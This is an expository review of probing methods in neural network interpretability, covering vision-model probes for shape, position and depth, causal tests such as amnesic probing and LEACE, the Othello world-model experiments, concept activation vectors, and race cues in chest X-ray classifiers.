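A probe may need only a few telling parts, such as a beak, to predict a shape class. To find out how much of the outline a network represents, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, trained probes to predict whether each pixel belonged to an object. Other probes also predicted each pixel's class. The simplest probe was linear, taking weighted sums of the activations in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and a larger version had three layers.

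The score is the overlap between the predicted and the true region, divided by the area that either of them covers, and averaged over the categories. This score is never near zero for the task with only two categories. If background fills 70% of the pixels, for example, answering "background" everywhere scores 70% for background and 0% for objects, or 35% on average. The untrained network is again the more useful baseline. These are the results for the last layer of ResNet-50:

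| Network under the probe | Object or background, linear | Object or background, three layers | Class of each pixel, linear | Class of each pixel, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, frozen | 48.0% | 58.0% | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 70.6% | 79.8% | 50.9% | 61.6% |
| Trained together with the probe | 80.2% | 82.2% | 62.7% | 68.1% |

The bottom row is the skyline. The ImageNet network was trained to name objects, with no labels showing where they end. This training closed about 70% of the gap between the untrained network and the skyline for the linear probe, and 90% for the larger one.

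The linear probe's score for outlines rose from 44.7% at the first of the network's five stages to 52.7%, 59.6% and 70.8% at the next three, then stayed level. Its score for the class of each pixel was 10.9% at the third stage, 33.9% at the fourth and 50.9% at the fifth. The probe can thus read outlines at earlier stages than it can read the class of what they enclose. Islam and colleagues find a surprising amount of shape even in the early stages. This is doubtful for the first stage, whose score is lower than that of the untrained network's last layer.

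A probe could correctly outline a dog in an ordinary photograph without a representation of shape, by marking everything furry as "object". When Islam and colleagues tested the probes on repainted photographs, the scores for the ImageNet network fell to 45.7% for outlines and 8.5% for classes. A network trained on repainted pictures scored higher, at 60.3% and 26.4%. Much of the shape information that the probes seemed to read from the ImageNet network therefore depended on texture.

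### Position

A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, so its activations may not record position. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested this with a probe that had to produce the same target for every picture, a smooth ramp from dark at the left edge to bright at the right. Because this target doesn't depend on the picture's content, the probe can succeed only if the activations contain information about position. The table shows the rank correlation between the probe's output and the true ramp.

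| What the probe reads | Photographs | Plain black pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| VGG16, trained on ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-152, trained on ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.99 |

On a black picture every pixel is identical, so the position information must come from the network. Islam, Jia and Bruce trace it to zero padding, the border of zeros that most networks add around a picture so that a filter can sit at its very edge. A filter that covers part of this border responds differently from one in the interior, and each further layer carries the difference further inwards. When Islam et al. removed the padding from VGG16, the probe did much worse. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), found that zero padding encodes more absolute position information than other common kinds of padding.

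Zero padding is part of the architecture, so only a comparison with an untrained network that has the same padding could show how much training contributed.

The ramp also measures the position of each activation, not the position of the pictured object. Averaging over positions removes most of the information about where the object is, but not necessarily all of it. If padding makes one channel respond more strongly near the left edge, that channel's average will be higher when the object is on the left. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) showed that position information can remain after averaging in this way, as a pattern across channels. Shuffling the channels damaged this information but did little harm to object recognition.

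### Depth in a vision transformer

Distance is a harder case, because a flat picture doesn't contain it directly. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) probed a vision transformer trained only to classify pictures. For each of a picture's 196 patches, some probes predicted whether the patch contained a boundary that most human annotators had marked. Others, used on photographs of rooms, predicted the patch's average distance from the camera. The score for boundaries is average precision, which is 1 if the probe ranks every patch with a boundary above every patch without one. A random ranking would score about 0.34, the share of boundary patches in the test set.

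| Layer | Boundaries, trained | Boundaries, untrained | Error in depth, trained | Error in depth, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the first block) | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.13 m | 1.20 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.875 m | 1.11 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.875 m | 1.12 m |
| 12 (last) | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.99 m | 1.09 m |

Training the network to classify images made both properties easier to decode from its middle layers than from those of an untrained network, but most of this gain was gone by the last layer. Shape similarly becomes harder to decode near the output of AlexNet and ResNet-50.

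Sanghavi mainly concludes that probes read boundaries best at layer 5 and depth best at layer 8, because depth requires combining clues from the whole picture. The evidence for this order is weak, because the error in depth is the same at layers 5 and 8 to the nearest millimetre. The two properties may well peak together. Depth does improve later than boundaries in the early layers. By layer 3, boundaries had almost reached their peak, while the error in depth was still 1.08 m.

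The untrained network's probe also predicted depth better than always guessing the average would. Sanghavi suggests that the probe used position. In photographs of rooms, the bottom of the picture tends to be closer to the camera than the top, and a vision transformer adds a code for each patch's position to its input. The trained network's error was about a fifth lower than the untrained network's, so it must provide information about depth beyond this regularity. A probe given only the patch's position would be a more direct control.

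### Pairs of pictures that differ in one respect

Ordinary photographs make it hard to tell what a probe has learned. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina et al., 2025) fits logistic regressions for colours, textures and other concepts to each layer of image classifiers, an approach related to concept activation vectors. CLIP labels each picture according to whether a concept appears in it. This takes little effort and covers many concepts, but a probe can learn CLIP's mistakes, and a probe for "striped" may detect zebras instead of stripes.

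One solution is to build pictures that differ only in the property. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* does this with a driving simulator. Two pictures of a street might be identical except that a truck's left indicator is on in one and its right indicator is on in the other. Other sets vary whether a pedestrian is there, which side of the road they are on, or which way they are walking. The method applies directly to classifiers, but the results don't, because the networks in the paper are vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures.

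*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* also condensed each layer of the vision network in two ways, by averaging all patches together and by averaging the left and right parts of the picture separately. For the truck's indicator, probes on the overall average did little better than guessing. With separate averages and the truck 5 metres away, the best model scored about 85%, where 0 is guessing and 100% is perfect. If the researchers had used only the overall average, they might have concluded that the vision network did not encode which indicator was on.

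The object's size in the picture also mattered. A pedestrian 30 metres away takes up only 49 × 92 pixels of a 1,920 × 1,080 picture. At 20 metres or more, a bicycle's direction was practically unreadable even with separate averages, while a pedestrian's presence was still readable at longer distances, with lower accuracy. Whether the network represents direction therefore depends on how large the object appears.

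Even when a property is perfectly controlled, the picture can still contain shortcuts. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, rendered scenes with a red and a blue ball and moved the camera around them, adjusting it so that the centres of both balls always fell on the same two pixels. Linear probes on eight frozen networks, including image generators and self-supervised networks, predicted the viewing direction to within a few degrees on new scenes. But a small network that received only measurements of the balls and their shadows, such as their areas, was also accurate to within a few degrees. The test therefore could not show whether the frozen networks represented viewing direction or only the sizes of things in the picture.

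Ding tested the small network and the probes on camera positions outside the range used to fit the probes. The small network's error rose to 63 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing, while the probes' error stayed at 6 to 8 degrees for seven of the eight frozen networks. This test was much more informative than another thousand pictures from inside the range would have been.

### A design for testing a new property

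Suppose we want to know whether a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet represents which way an animal or a vehicle faces. Direction is a good test case because training often includes mirrored copies of the pictures under the same label, so distinguishing the two directions doesn't help the network classify them.

1. **Make the property independent of the class.** Collect side views from 60 classes, cut out the objects, centre them on a plain background and add a mirrored copy of each. Every class then faces left exactly half of the time, so the class is no clue to the direction. Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used picture sets built on this principle to separate shape from category.
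2. **Hold out whole classes.** Fit the probe on 40 classes, choose its penalty on 10 others, and test it on the last 10. Otherwise the probe could learn one rule for horses and another for lorries, much as a probe for latitude can learn the location of each country. Rotate the classes so that each one is in the test set once.
3. **Keep related pictures together.** A photograph and its mirrored copy belong on the same side of the split. Splitting by class does this automatically, but other designs need care. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026), which probes a video network for motion, puts all clips from one video in the same group for this reason.
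4. **Keep some spatial detail.** Store each layer's activations both as one average per channel and as separate averages for the cells of a 3 × 3 grid. A probe can use the grid to find out whether the head is to the left or right of the tail.
5. **Probe several layers.** Include an early one, several in the middle, and the last one before and after the network's own averaging.
6. **Run the same probe on the baselines.** These are the pixels, shrunk to a manageable size, and several untrained copies of ResNet-50 with different random weights, condensed in the same way. As a skyline, train another copy directly to tell left from right, using the same split.

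The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of classes. A thousand test pictures from ten classes may all share the peculiarities of those ten, so the margin of error should come from resampling whole classes.

| Pattern of results | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Pixels score as high as the trained network | The direction was easy to read from the picture, and the score is no evidence that the network did anything to it. |
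| Pixels score low, and the untrained and trained networks score equally high | The architecture makes the direction readable, as it may do for position through zero padding. |
| The trained network scores clearly above the untrained ones | Learning to name objects made the direction more readable, although no label mentioned it. |
| The trained network scores clearly below the untrained ones | Training weakened the direction, as it did the unneeded properties in Hermann and Lampinen's networks. |
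| The score is high in the middle layers and low at the end | The last layers make the direction harder to read, so a probe on the last layer alone would miss it. |
| The grid scores high and the overall average scores low | The direction lies in the arrangement of the activations across the picture, and no channel's average records it in a form a linear probe can read. |
| The score is high on new pictures of familiar classes and low on new classes | The probe has learned separate rules for the classes. There is no evidence of a shared direction for "facing left". |
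| Everything scores near chance, including the skyline | The pictures or labels are unsuitable, for example because the objects are too small. |
| Everything scores near chance except the skyline | The frozen network doesn't hold the direction in a form that this kind of probe can read. |

In the last case, a probe with a hidden layer is worth trying on the same split. If it succeeds where the linear probe failed, and outperforms the same probe trained on pixels and on the untrained networks, the trained network encodes the direction in a non-linear form. If it fails too, the direction isn't easy to find in the network, though it may still be present.

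## Whether the network uses what a probe can read

Suppose a probe can read from a ResNet-50 which way an animal faces, even for new classes, and does so far more accurately than from the pixels or from untrained networks. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The property is readable from this layer, beyond what the baselines and controls can explain.
2. Later layers read whatever is readable in the layers before them.
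3. So the network uses the property to produce its output.

A network uses a property if altering how the representation encodes it changes the output. A property can be readable without being used, and the difference matters in practice. For example, if a probe can read a patient's race from a network that diagnoses chest X-rays, race may or may not affect the diagnosis.

### Readable but idle

A probe can read a property from a layer even when the network does not use that property. Suppose the last layer before the output has three units, a, b and c, and the network's score for "mug" is 2a − b + 0c. If c is 1 for photographs taken indoors and 0 for all others, a probe can read "indoors" from this layer without error. But c has a weight of zero, so changing it never changes the score for "mug".

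Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that something similar can happen in trained networks. Their networks learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one training set, they kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on an equally large random sample with mixed tenses. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject is singular or plural, and again for the object. The table shows the accuracy of probes on a network that reads the words in order and averages the results, where guessing would score 50%.

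| Probed property | Network trained on mixed sentences | Network trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Probes could read the property almost equally well whether or not it could have helped the network with its task. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which were already trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for networks trained on all the data. Even then, holding tense constant in the training data made almost no difference to probe accuracy.

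They also built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, where it was irrelevant to the task. Probes could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance, though the accuracy was lower in networks with fewer units. A network with spare capacity may retain information that it doesn't need.

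These experiments have two limitations. The automatic labels for tense agreed with the standard ones only 89% of the time, so the training data probably included some present-tense sentences. Also, keeping tense constant in training gave the network no reason to use it, but the output might still change if the network were given a present-tense sentence. Testing whether a network uses a property requires changing the representation and seeing what happens to the output.

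### Erasing a direction

The simplest change is to remove the direction that a linear probe reads. If h is the representation and w is the list of the probe's weights, the edited representation is

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), then h · w = 4 and ‖w‖² = 2, so we subtract (4/2)w = (2, 2) from h and get (1, −1). Applying the same formula to any input makes the probe's weighted sum zero, so this probe can no longer tell inputs apart.

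Whether the output changes depends on how the next layer weights the two activations. With weights (1, −1), its result is 3 − 1 = 2 before the edit and 1 − (−1) = 2 after it. With weights (1, 0), the result drops from 3 to 1, so of these two networks, only the second uses what the probe reads.

Projecting out a probe's direction once is often not enough to remove the property. Suppose the first activation is z + n and the second is n, where z is the property (0 or 1) and n is something unrelated, such as the brightness of the picture. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers z exactly, because n cancels out. Removing that direction sets both activations to n + z/2, so a second probe can still partly read z.

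Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, addresses this by repeating the removal. It trains a probe, removes the directions the probe reads, and trains another probe on what is left, until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common label. In the example, the second round removes the only remaining direction, which erases the brightness along with the property.

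### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased each property from BERT's last layer and measured how often its output still matched the correct word. Before erasure, the output matched 94% of the time. The task was easy because the words were visible in the input.

Removing anything from a representation may hurt the network's performance, so the experiment included two controls. The first removed random directions, as many as were removed to erase the property. The second gave the network the correct label of the erased property as an extra input and retrained the output stage to use it. If performance fell because the property was lost, adding the label should restore it.

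| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | After random removal | After erasure, with labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
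| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

A linear probe could read where phrases start and end from BERT with 83 to 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Yet erasing this information did not hurt BERT's word prediction. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probe score does not mean the network later uses the property. They add that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

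"Amnesic Probing" also reports that probe accuracy was practically uncorrelated with the damage from erasure, but six properties are too few for this to be more than very weak evidence. Across those properties, BERT's accuracy fell further the more directions were removed, without exception. Erasing the type of grammatical link removed nearly all of the 768 dimensions BERT uses to represent each word. Each round of erasure removes about one direction per label, so properties with many labels tend to lose more directions regardless of how much BERT relies on them.

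The results also changed when BERT could not see the words it had to predict, as in its training. Accuracy before erasure was about 57%. Erasing information about the type of grammatical link reduced it to 4.7%, but so did removing random directions. Erasing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and about phrase ends by 1.5 points, slightly more than random removal did. BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries after all when it has to fill a gap.

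### More precise erasure

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests with two newer methods. Mean projection finds the directions to remove without training a probe. For each label, the direction is the average representation of the examples with that label minus the average of all the others. In the brightness example, the averages for z = 1 and z = 0 differ only in the first activation, so mean projection removes (1, 0) and leaves the brightness intact in the second. LEACE also uses the labels to choose what to remove, and has been proven to remove everything a linear probe could read.

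The table shows how often BERT's output still matched the visible word after erasure, compared with 94.1% before. The figures in brackets are for removing the same number of random directions instead.

| Erased property | Iterative projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
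| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the property with iterative projection, so those two results are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. Mean projection and LEACE needed to remove only 12 to 45 directions. Removing that many random directions lowered accuracy by less than half a point, while removing the property lowered it by 4 to 29 points. Supplying the correct labels afterwards raised accuracy to about 97% with both methods for all three properties.

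BERT's output stage therefore seems to use these properties, but much less than the first study suggested. Erasing the type of grammatical link causes a drop of 7 or 15 points, depending on the precise method, instead of 87. This property now matters less than the detailed parts of speech, although iterative projection had ranked it first. The two precise methods differ by a factor of two here, so the measured size of such an effect is only approximate. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not repeat the test for phrase boundaries because the data was not available.

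Other interventions have given results more favourable to probes. In a 2018 study described by Belinkov, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to read whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, then nudged a language model's activations in the direction that improved the probe's answer. This had little effect on ordinary text but helped the model choose the right verb form in sentences designed to test agreement. The researchers concluded that probes can identify features the model uses. Belinkov contrasts this with the conclusion of Elazar and colleagues that probes do not always do so, but the two conclusions are compatible.

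### Swapping the probed component between inputs

Erasure sets the probed component to a value that may never occur for a real input, which could disturb later layers for reasons unrelated to the property. Activation patching avoids part of this problem by copying activations from one real input into the network's calculation for another. Barez and colleagues describe a version for probes that copies only the component the probe reads. If h₁ is the representation of an input with the property and h₂ that of an input without it, the edited version of h₂ is

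h̃₂ = h₂ + ((h₁ − h₂) · w / ‖w‖²) w

Let the layer's outputs for two inputs be h₁ = (3, 1) and h₂ = (0, 2), and let the probe's weights be w = (1, 1). The probe's weighted sums are 4 and 2. To raise the second sum by 2, we add (1, 1) to h₂ and get (1, 3), so the probe now gives 4 for both inputs. A next layer with weights (1, −1) still gives −2 for the second input, while the output of one with weights (1, 0) changes from 0 to 1.

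To test whether a network uses a property, a researcher can copy the component that encodes it from one input's activations into another's. If the output for the second input shifts towards what the first input's value of the property would produce, the copied component is enough to cause that shift. For a language model, one might copy the component for grammatical number from "the dogs" to "the dog" and check whether the model now prefers "bark" to "barks". The researcher still has to choose which layer and word to edit, and copying in the wrong place may do nothing even if the model uses the property elsewhere.

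### A network that plays Othello

The clearest case of researchers probing a property and then showing that the network uses it comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white stones on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap a line of the opponent's stones between two of the player's own, and the trapped stones change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of many stones, which can change several times during a game.

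In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random Othello games, written as lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". The model never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to name a legal next move 99.99% of the time. They also trained a model without any of the games that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings. When tested on the full range of games, it was still right 99.98% of the time, so it can't have just memorised sequences.

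Linear probes trained to read the colour of the stone, if any, on each square were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the figure of about 27% for an untrained model. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the untrained model.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses this board by editing it. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the model's activations by gradient descent until the probe classified one square as a different colour. They repeated the edit in each of the following layers, then had the model predict the next move. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

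| Edited boards | Errors without the edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Not reachable in any legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

After the edit, the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the new board almost perfectly. The unreachable boards are the harder test because no game in the training data could have led to them, so the model must have computed the moves from the edited board, square by square.

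Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, made the edit much simpler by using the directions of their linear probes, which read whose stone is on each square. To turn an opponent's stone into one of the player's own, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations in each layer, and errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction removed a stone from the board, and errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

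The model sometimes has another way to find legal moves besides its representation of the board. In the second half of the game, the list of legal moves was often correct at an earlier layer than the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model seems to use the board alongside any such rules.

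The Othello experiments also show that a failed probe is poor evidence that the network doesn't use a property. The model's moves depended on colours that linear probes read poorly. Elazar and colleagues write that a network can't use information that a probe reads no better than chance, but this is too strong if the probe is linear.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them represent the board in very similar ways. This makes it less likely that the board representation is peculiar to one model, but the evidence that a model uses this representation comes from experiments that edit it.

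### Concept activation vectors

For image classifiers, researchers often use a test that makes no edit at all. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, asked how the output would respond to an extremely small step in the direction a probe reads. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the method works as follows:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and store their activations at layer l.
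2. Fit a linear probe to separate the two sets. Its list of weights, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v.
3. For each zebra picture x, calculate how fast the zebra score s rises when the activations move along v. This is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇s(f_l(x)) · v, where ∇s lists how fast the score rises with each activation.
4. Report the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

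If ∇s is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more stripes would raise the zebra score for this picture. For the idle unit c in the mug example, the derivative is always zero, no matter how well a probe can read c.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and discard the concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. They found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and arms for dumbbells in two widely used ImageNet classifiers. Dots at first seemed to matter for zebras in one layer, but the repetitions did not confirm this.

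They also tested the method on networks for which they roughly knew the answer. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the picture. The method's scores closely matched this accuracy. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and for cucumbers they did so more when captions were less reliable. Fifty people judged two of the networks from saliency maps and picked the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

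In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the score for one kind of aneurysm was high for the mild grade, although doctors associate that sign with the moderate grade. The network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones, and the test pointed to a plausible cause of this known error.

The score counts only whether each derivative is positive, so a concept with a tiny effect on every zebra picture scores as high as one with a huge effect. It is also sensitive to the choice of layer. *Probing the Probes* calculated scores for the concept "dog" in all 1,000 ImageNet classes. As expected, they were high for dog breeds and near 50% for most other classes, but several late layers showed no clear peak for dogs. High probe accuracy in a layer did not guarantee sensible scores. How readability changes with depth also depends on the concept. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing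 Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, found that "snake" became more readable towards the end of a ResNet-18, while a texture concept peaked in the middle. They suggest that later layers combine the texture into concepts closer to the classes. If so, the network may use a property even though it is hard to read near the output.

*ICON decomposition* (2026) describes two further problems. First, scores are unstable. They can shift substantially when the example pictures change slightly, and adjacent layers often give inconsistent results. Second, a concept's score includes the effect of other concepts that often occur with it. If most of the striped examples are animals, the vector for stripes will partly point towards "animal".

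*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that noise can also pull a probe's weights away from the concept's own direction. In the example with brightness, the probe's weights are (1, −1), but the property changes only the first activation. If the next layer adds the two activations, its result is 1 higher whenever the property holds. Yet the derivative of that sum along (1, −1) is zero, so the test would wrongly find that the property has no effect. The study recommends replacing the probe's weights with a vector based on how the activations vary with the concept. It also recommends taking all the examples from a single class, so that differences between classes can't influence the direction.

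### Backup copies

If the output doesn't change after an edit, the network may still use the property. Suppose two units both record whether a picture shows stripes, and the next layer responds if either of them is active. Switching off one unit then changes nothing, even though the network uses information about stripes. The Othello model behaves somewhat like this. When Li and colleagues changed a stone in one layer only, the next layer often restored the original colour from activations they had not edited, so they repeated the edit in every later layer.

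Ravichander and colleagues write that if a network keeps its accuracy while a property is suppressed, the network does not need the property for the task. It may still use the property when it is available. The conclusion holds only if the erasure removed every copy of the property, including non-linear ones, which methods based on linear probes can miss.

A change in the output can also mislead, because erasing or swapping a property affects whatever is correlated with it. Removing the same number of random directions controls for the amount of damage, but not for the loss of a particular correlated property. For example, if every sentence about the past in a dataset also mentions a date, no edit based on that dataset can separate tense from dates.

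### Mappings that are too flexible

A more flexible intervention can find a property that the network doesn't compute. To test whether a network follows each step of an algorithm, some researchers train an invertible mapping that converts a layer's activations into new variables, one of which is supposed to hold the result of a particular step. They then swap that variable between two inputs, convert the variables back into activations, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. A linear mapping can only rotate or mirror the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens without that restriction.

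They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a suitable mapping exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for it. The main assumption is that no two inputs produce the same activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues showed is true of many language models. An unrestricted mapping can then carry out the algorithm itself, by working out which inputs the activations came from and choosing new activations that produce the required answer.

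The proof doesn't show whether such a mapping can be learned from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tested this. Their language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's inner step was to determine the order of the names. With a reversible neural network as the mapping, the swaps had the predicted effect in 100% of test cases, even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear mappings came close only in the fully trained model.

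An intervention can create an effect that the network does not produce on real inputs, which revives the old dispute about powerful probes. Suppose unit a tracks the property but has an outgoing weight of zero, while unit b has an outgoing weight of 1 but is zero for every real input. The output is then zero on all real inputs, and the network does not use the property. Swapping the component along (1, 1) from an input with activations (2, 0) into one with (0, 0) gives (1, 1), and the output becomes 1. A regularised probe would never find this direction, because b does not vary and so gets no weight. But a method that searches for the direction with the largest effect on the output might well find it.

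It therefore matters whether the mapping was trained on the labels or on the network's output. The Othello probes were trained only to match the true boards, not to produce the right moves. Nanda and colleagues also needed only one linear direction for each state of a square, so the objection is weak against their result. It is much stronger against a flexible mapping trained on the outputs it is supposed to explain, unless the same mapping fails on an untrained network.

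### What counts as a proper use of a probe

In their survey, Barez and colleagues list five proper and five improper uses of probes:

| Proper | Improper |
|---|---|
| Establishing that a network encodes a property | Claiming that the network uses the property |
| Comparing how strongly different layers encode it | Concluding from low accuracy that the network does not encode it |
| Auditing a network for sensitive information | Claiming to understand a mechanism from probes alone |
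| Generating hypotheses for causal tests | Supporting hypotheses about causes with probe results |
| Early detection or triage before further analysis | Evaluating alignment or safety from probe results |

The evidence above shows why the first two improper uses are wrong. Probes could read phrase boundaries in BERT, but those boundaries mattered little to its output, and linear probes largely missed the board state that the Othello model uses. The first proper use needs a qualification, because in many language models every property of the input is present at every layer. In those models, a probe can show only that the property is readable.

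The ban on using probe results to support causal hypotheses seems too strict. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, which found that models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when it was easier to extract, as measured by description length. If that holds more widely, a good probe score makes it somewhat more likely that the network uses the property. The score is still weak evidence, and an intervention should count for far more.

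An audit can rely on probes alone for some harms but not others. A successful probe is enough to show that someone with access to stored activations could infer a patient's illness. To show that a network treats people unfairly, an audit also needs evidence that the network uses what the probe reads. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), which examines systems that grade spoken language, counts a concept that should not affect the grade as a potential bias only if a probe can read it and a step along its direction would change the predicted grade.

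Barez and colleagues also propose six standards for studies that use probes:

- report control tasks
- keep probes as simple as possible
- test causal claims with amnesic probing or activation patching
- show the trend across layers, not only the best score
- keep claims about encoding apart from claims about causes
- repeat the experiment with other random seeds and data splits

The third standard should be more specific. Amnesic probing with iterative projection did less damage than removing random directions in two of the three repeated tests, so a study could follow the standard and still mistake general damage for evidence that the network uses the probed information. Mean projection or LEACE, together with the random-direction control, would be a better minimum.

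The line between triage and evaluating safety is the hardest to draw. A probe that warns when a model is about to do something harmful only has to be right often enough on the inputs the model will receive, even if the model doesn't use the property the probe reads. Researchers can measure this accuracy without any intervention. Barez and colleagues accept this standard for detection. But the absence of a warning doesn't show that the model is safe, since the model might represent the relevant property in a form that the probe cannot read.

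## Unwanted cues in image classifiers: backgrounds and patient race

Neural networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists normally can't do. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays to predict patients' self-reported race. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.95 to 0.99, and it was 0.96 or higher on X-rays from other hospitals. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and predicting it from disease labels gave 0.61. Banerjee and colleagues worried that a disease detector might rely on race and misjudge Black patients, and that radiologists looking at the same images wouldn't be able to tell that this had happened.

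### Probing disease detectors for race

Those networks had learned race from labels. To test whether a network also learns it without race labels, Banerjee and colleagues froze a network they had trained to detect diseases in X-rays from a Boston hospital, then fitted a linear probe for race to the last layer before the output. The probe's AUC for Black patients was 0.86. The researchers had reasoned beforehand that a successful probe would suggest the detector had implicitly learned to recognise race.

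In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), Glocker, Jones and colleagues doubted that the probe could support the conclusion of the "reading race" study, that such networks probably learn cues to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making". The published version, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), repeats the probe on several networks with the same architecture. The table shows results on CheXpert, a collection of 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients. Each AUC measures how well one group can be told from the other two.

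| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detector, trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detector, trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The second detector's training data contained no racial differences, and the third network was trained on photographs and no X-rays, yet probes predicted race as well from both as from the main detector. Probes for the patient's sex gave similar results, with AUCs above 0.90 for the photograph network and both kinds of detector. The original score is therefore no evidence that the main detector learned anything about race by training to detect disease. Features useful for distinguishing dogs from lorries also happen to separate the groups, and even random weighted sums of pixels preserve much of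 the difference.

The controls don't clear the detector, however. It could have inherited the information from the pixels and still rely on it.

### Three ways in which two tasks can be related

Glocker and colleagues use a toy example to explain the problem, in which one task is to name an object's colour and the other is to name its shape.

- **Scenario A.** Colour depends only on feature x₁ and shape only on x₂. A network that learns colour needs only x₁, so a probe for shape fails.
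- **Scenario B.** Both tasks need both features but weight them differently. A probe for shape succeeds, although shape is irrelevant to the network's answer about colour.
- **Scenario C.** Both tasks weight the features in much the same way, so whoever solves one has largely solved the other.

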